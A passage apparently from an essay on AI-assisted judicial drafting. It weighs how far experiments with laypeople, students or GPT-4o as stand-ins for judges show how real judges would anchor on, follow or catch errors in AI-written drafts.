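Researchers often use substitutes because judges are hard to recruit. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) took an experiment originally run on 31 American federal judges and reran it on GPT-4o. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of laypeople by citing earlier work that found no difference between how laypeople and professionals respond to such systems.

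The findings on anchoring probably apply best to the review of AI drafts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found anchoring in professional judges, and Thomson Reuters describes a study of 167 American federal magistrate judges that also found it. None of these studies used AI drafts, but there is little reason to think that judges susceptible to other anchors would be immune to a draft.

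The figures themselves carry over much less well. A judge knows the law and has seen hundreds of similar cases, so she should catch errors that a layperson cannot recognise. She also signs the ruling in her own name and may face an appeal. But she may be reviewing a 2,000-page record instead of five witness statements, and an important fact that the draft omits may be on page 97 of a transcript. The Spanish experiments therefore don't show that judges would follow bad drafts at the same rate, and the Los Angeles study doesn't show that they would catch most of the errors in a contested case.

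The Los Angeles results are most relevant to similar work, such as checking short files against a list of requirements. Even there, the students worked for four hours, while court staff would use the tool for months. Staff might learn where it tends to fail, or they might stop checking after hundreds of correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court that could show which happens.
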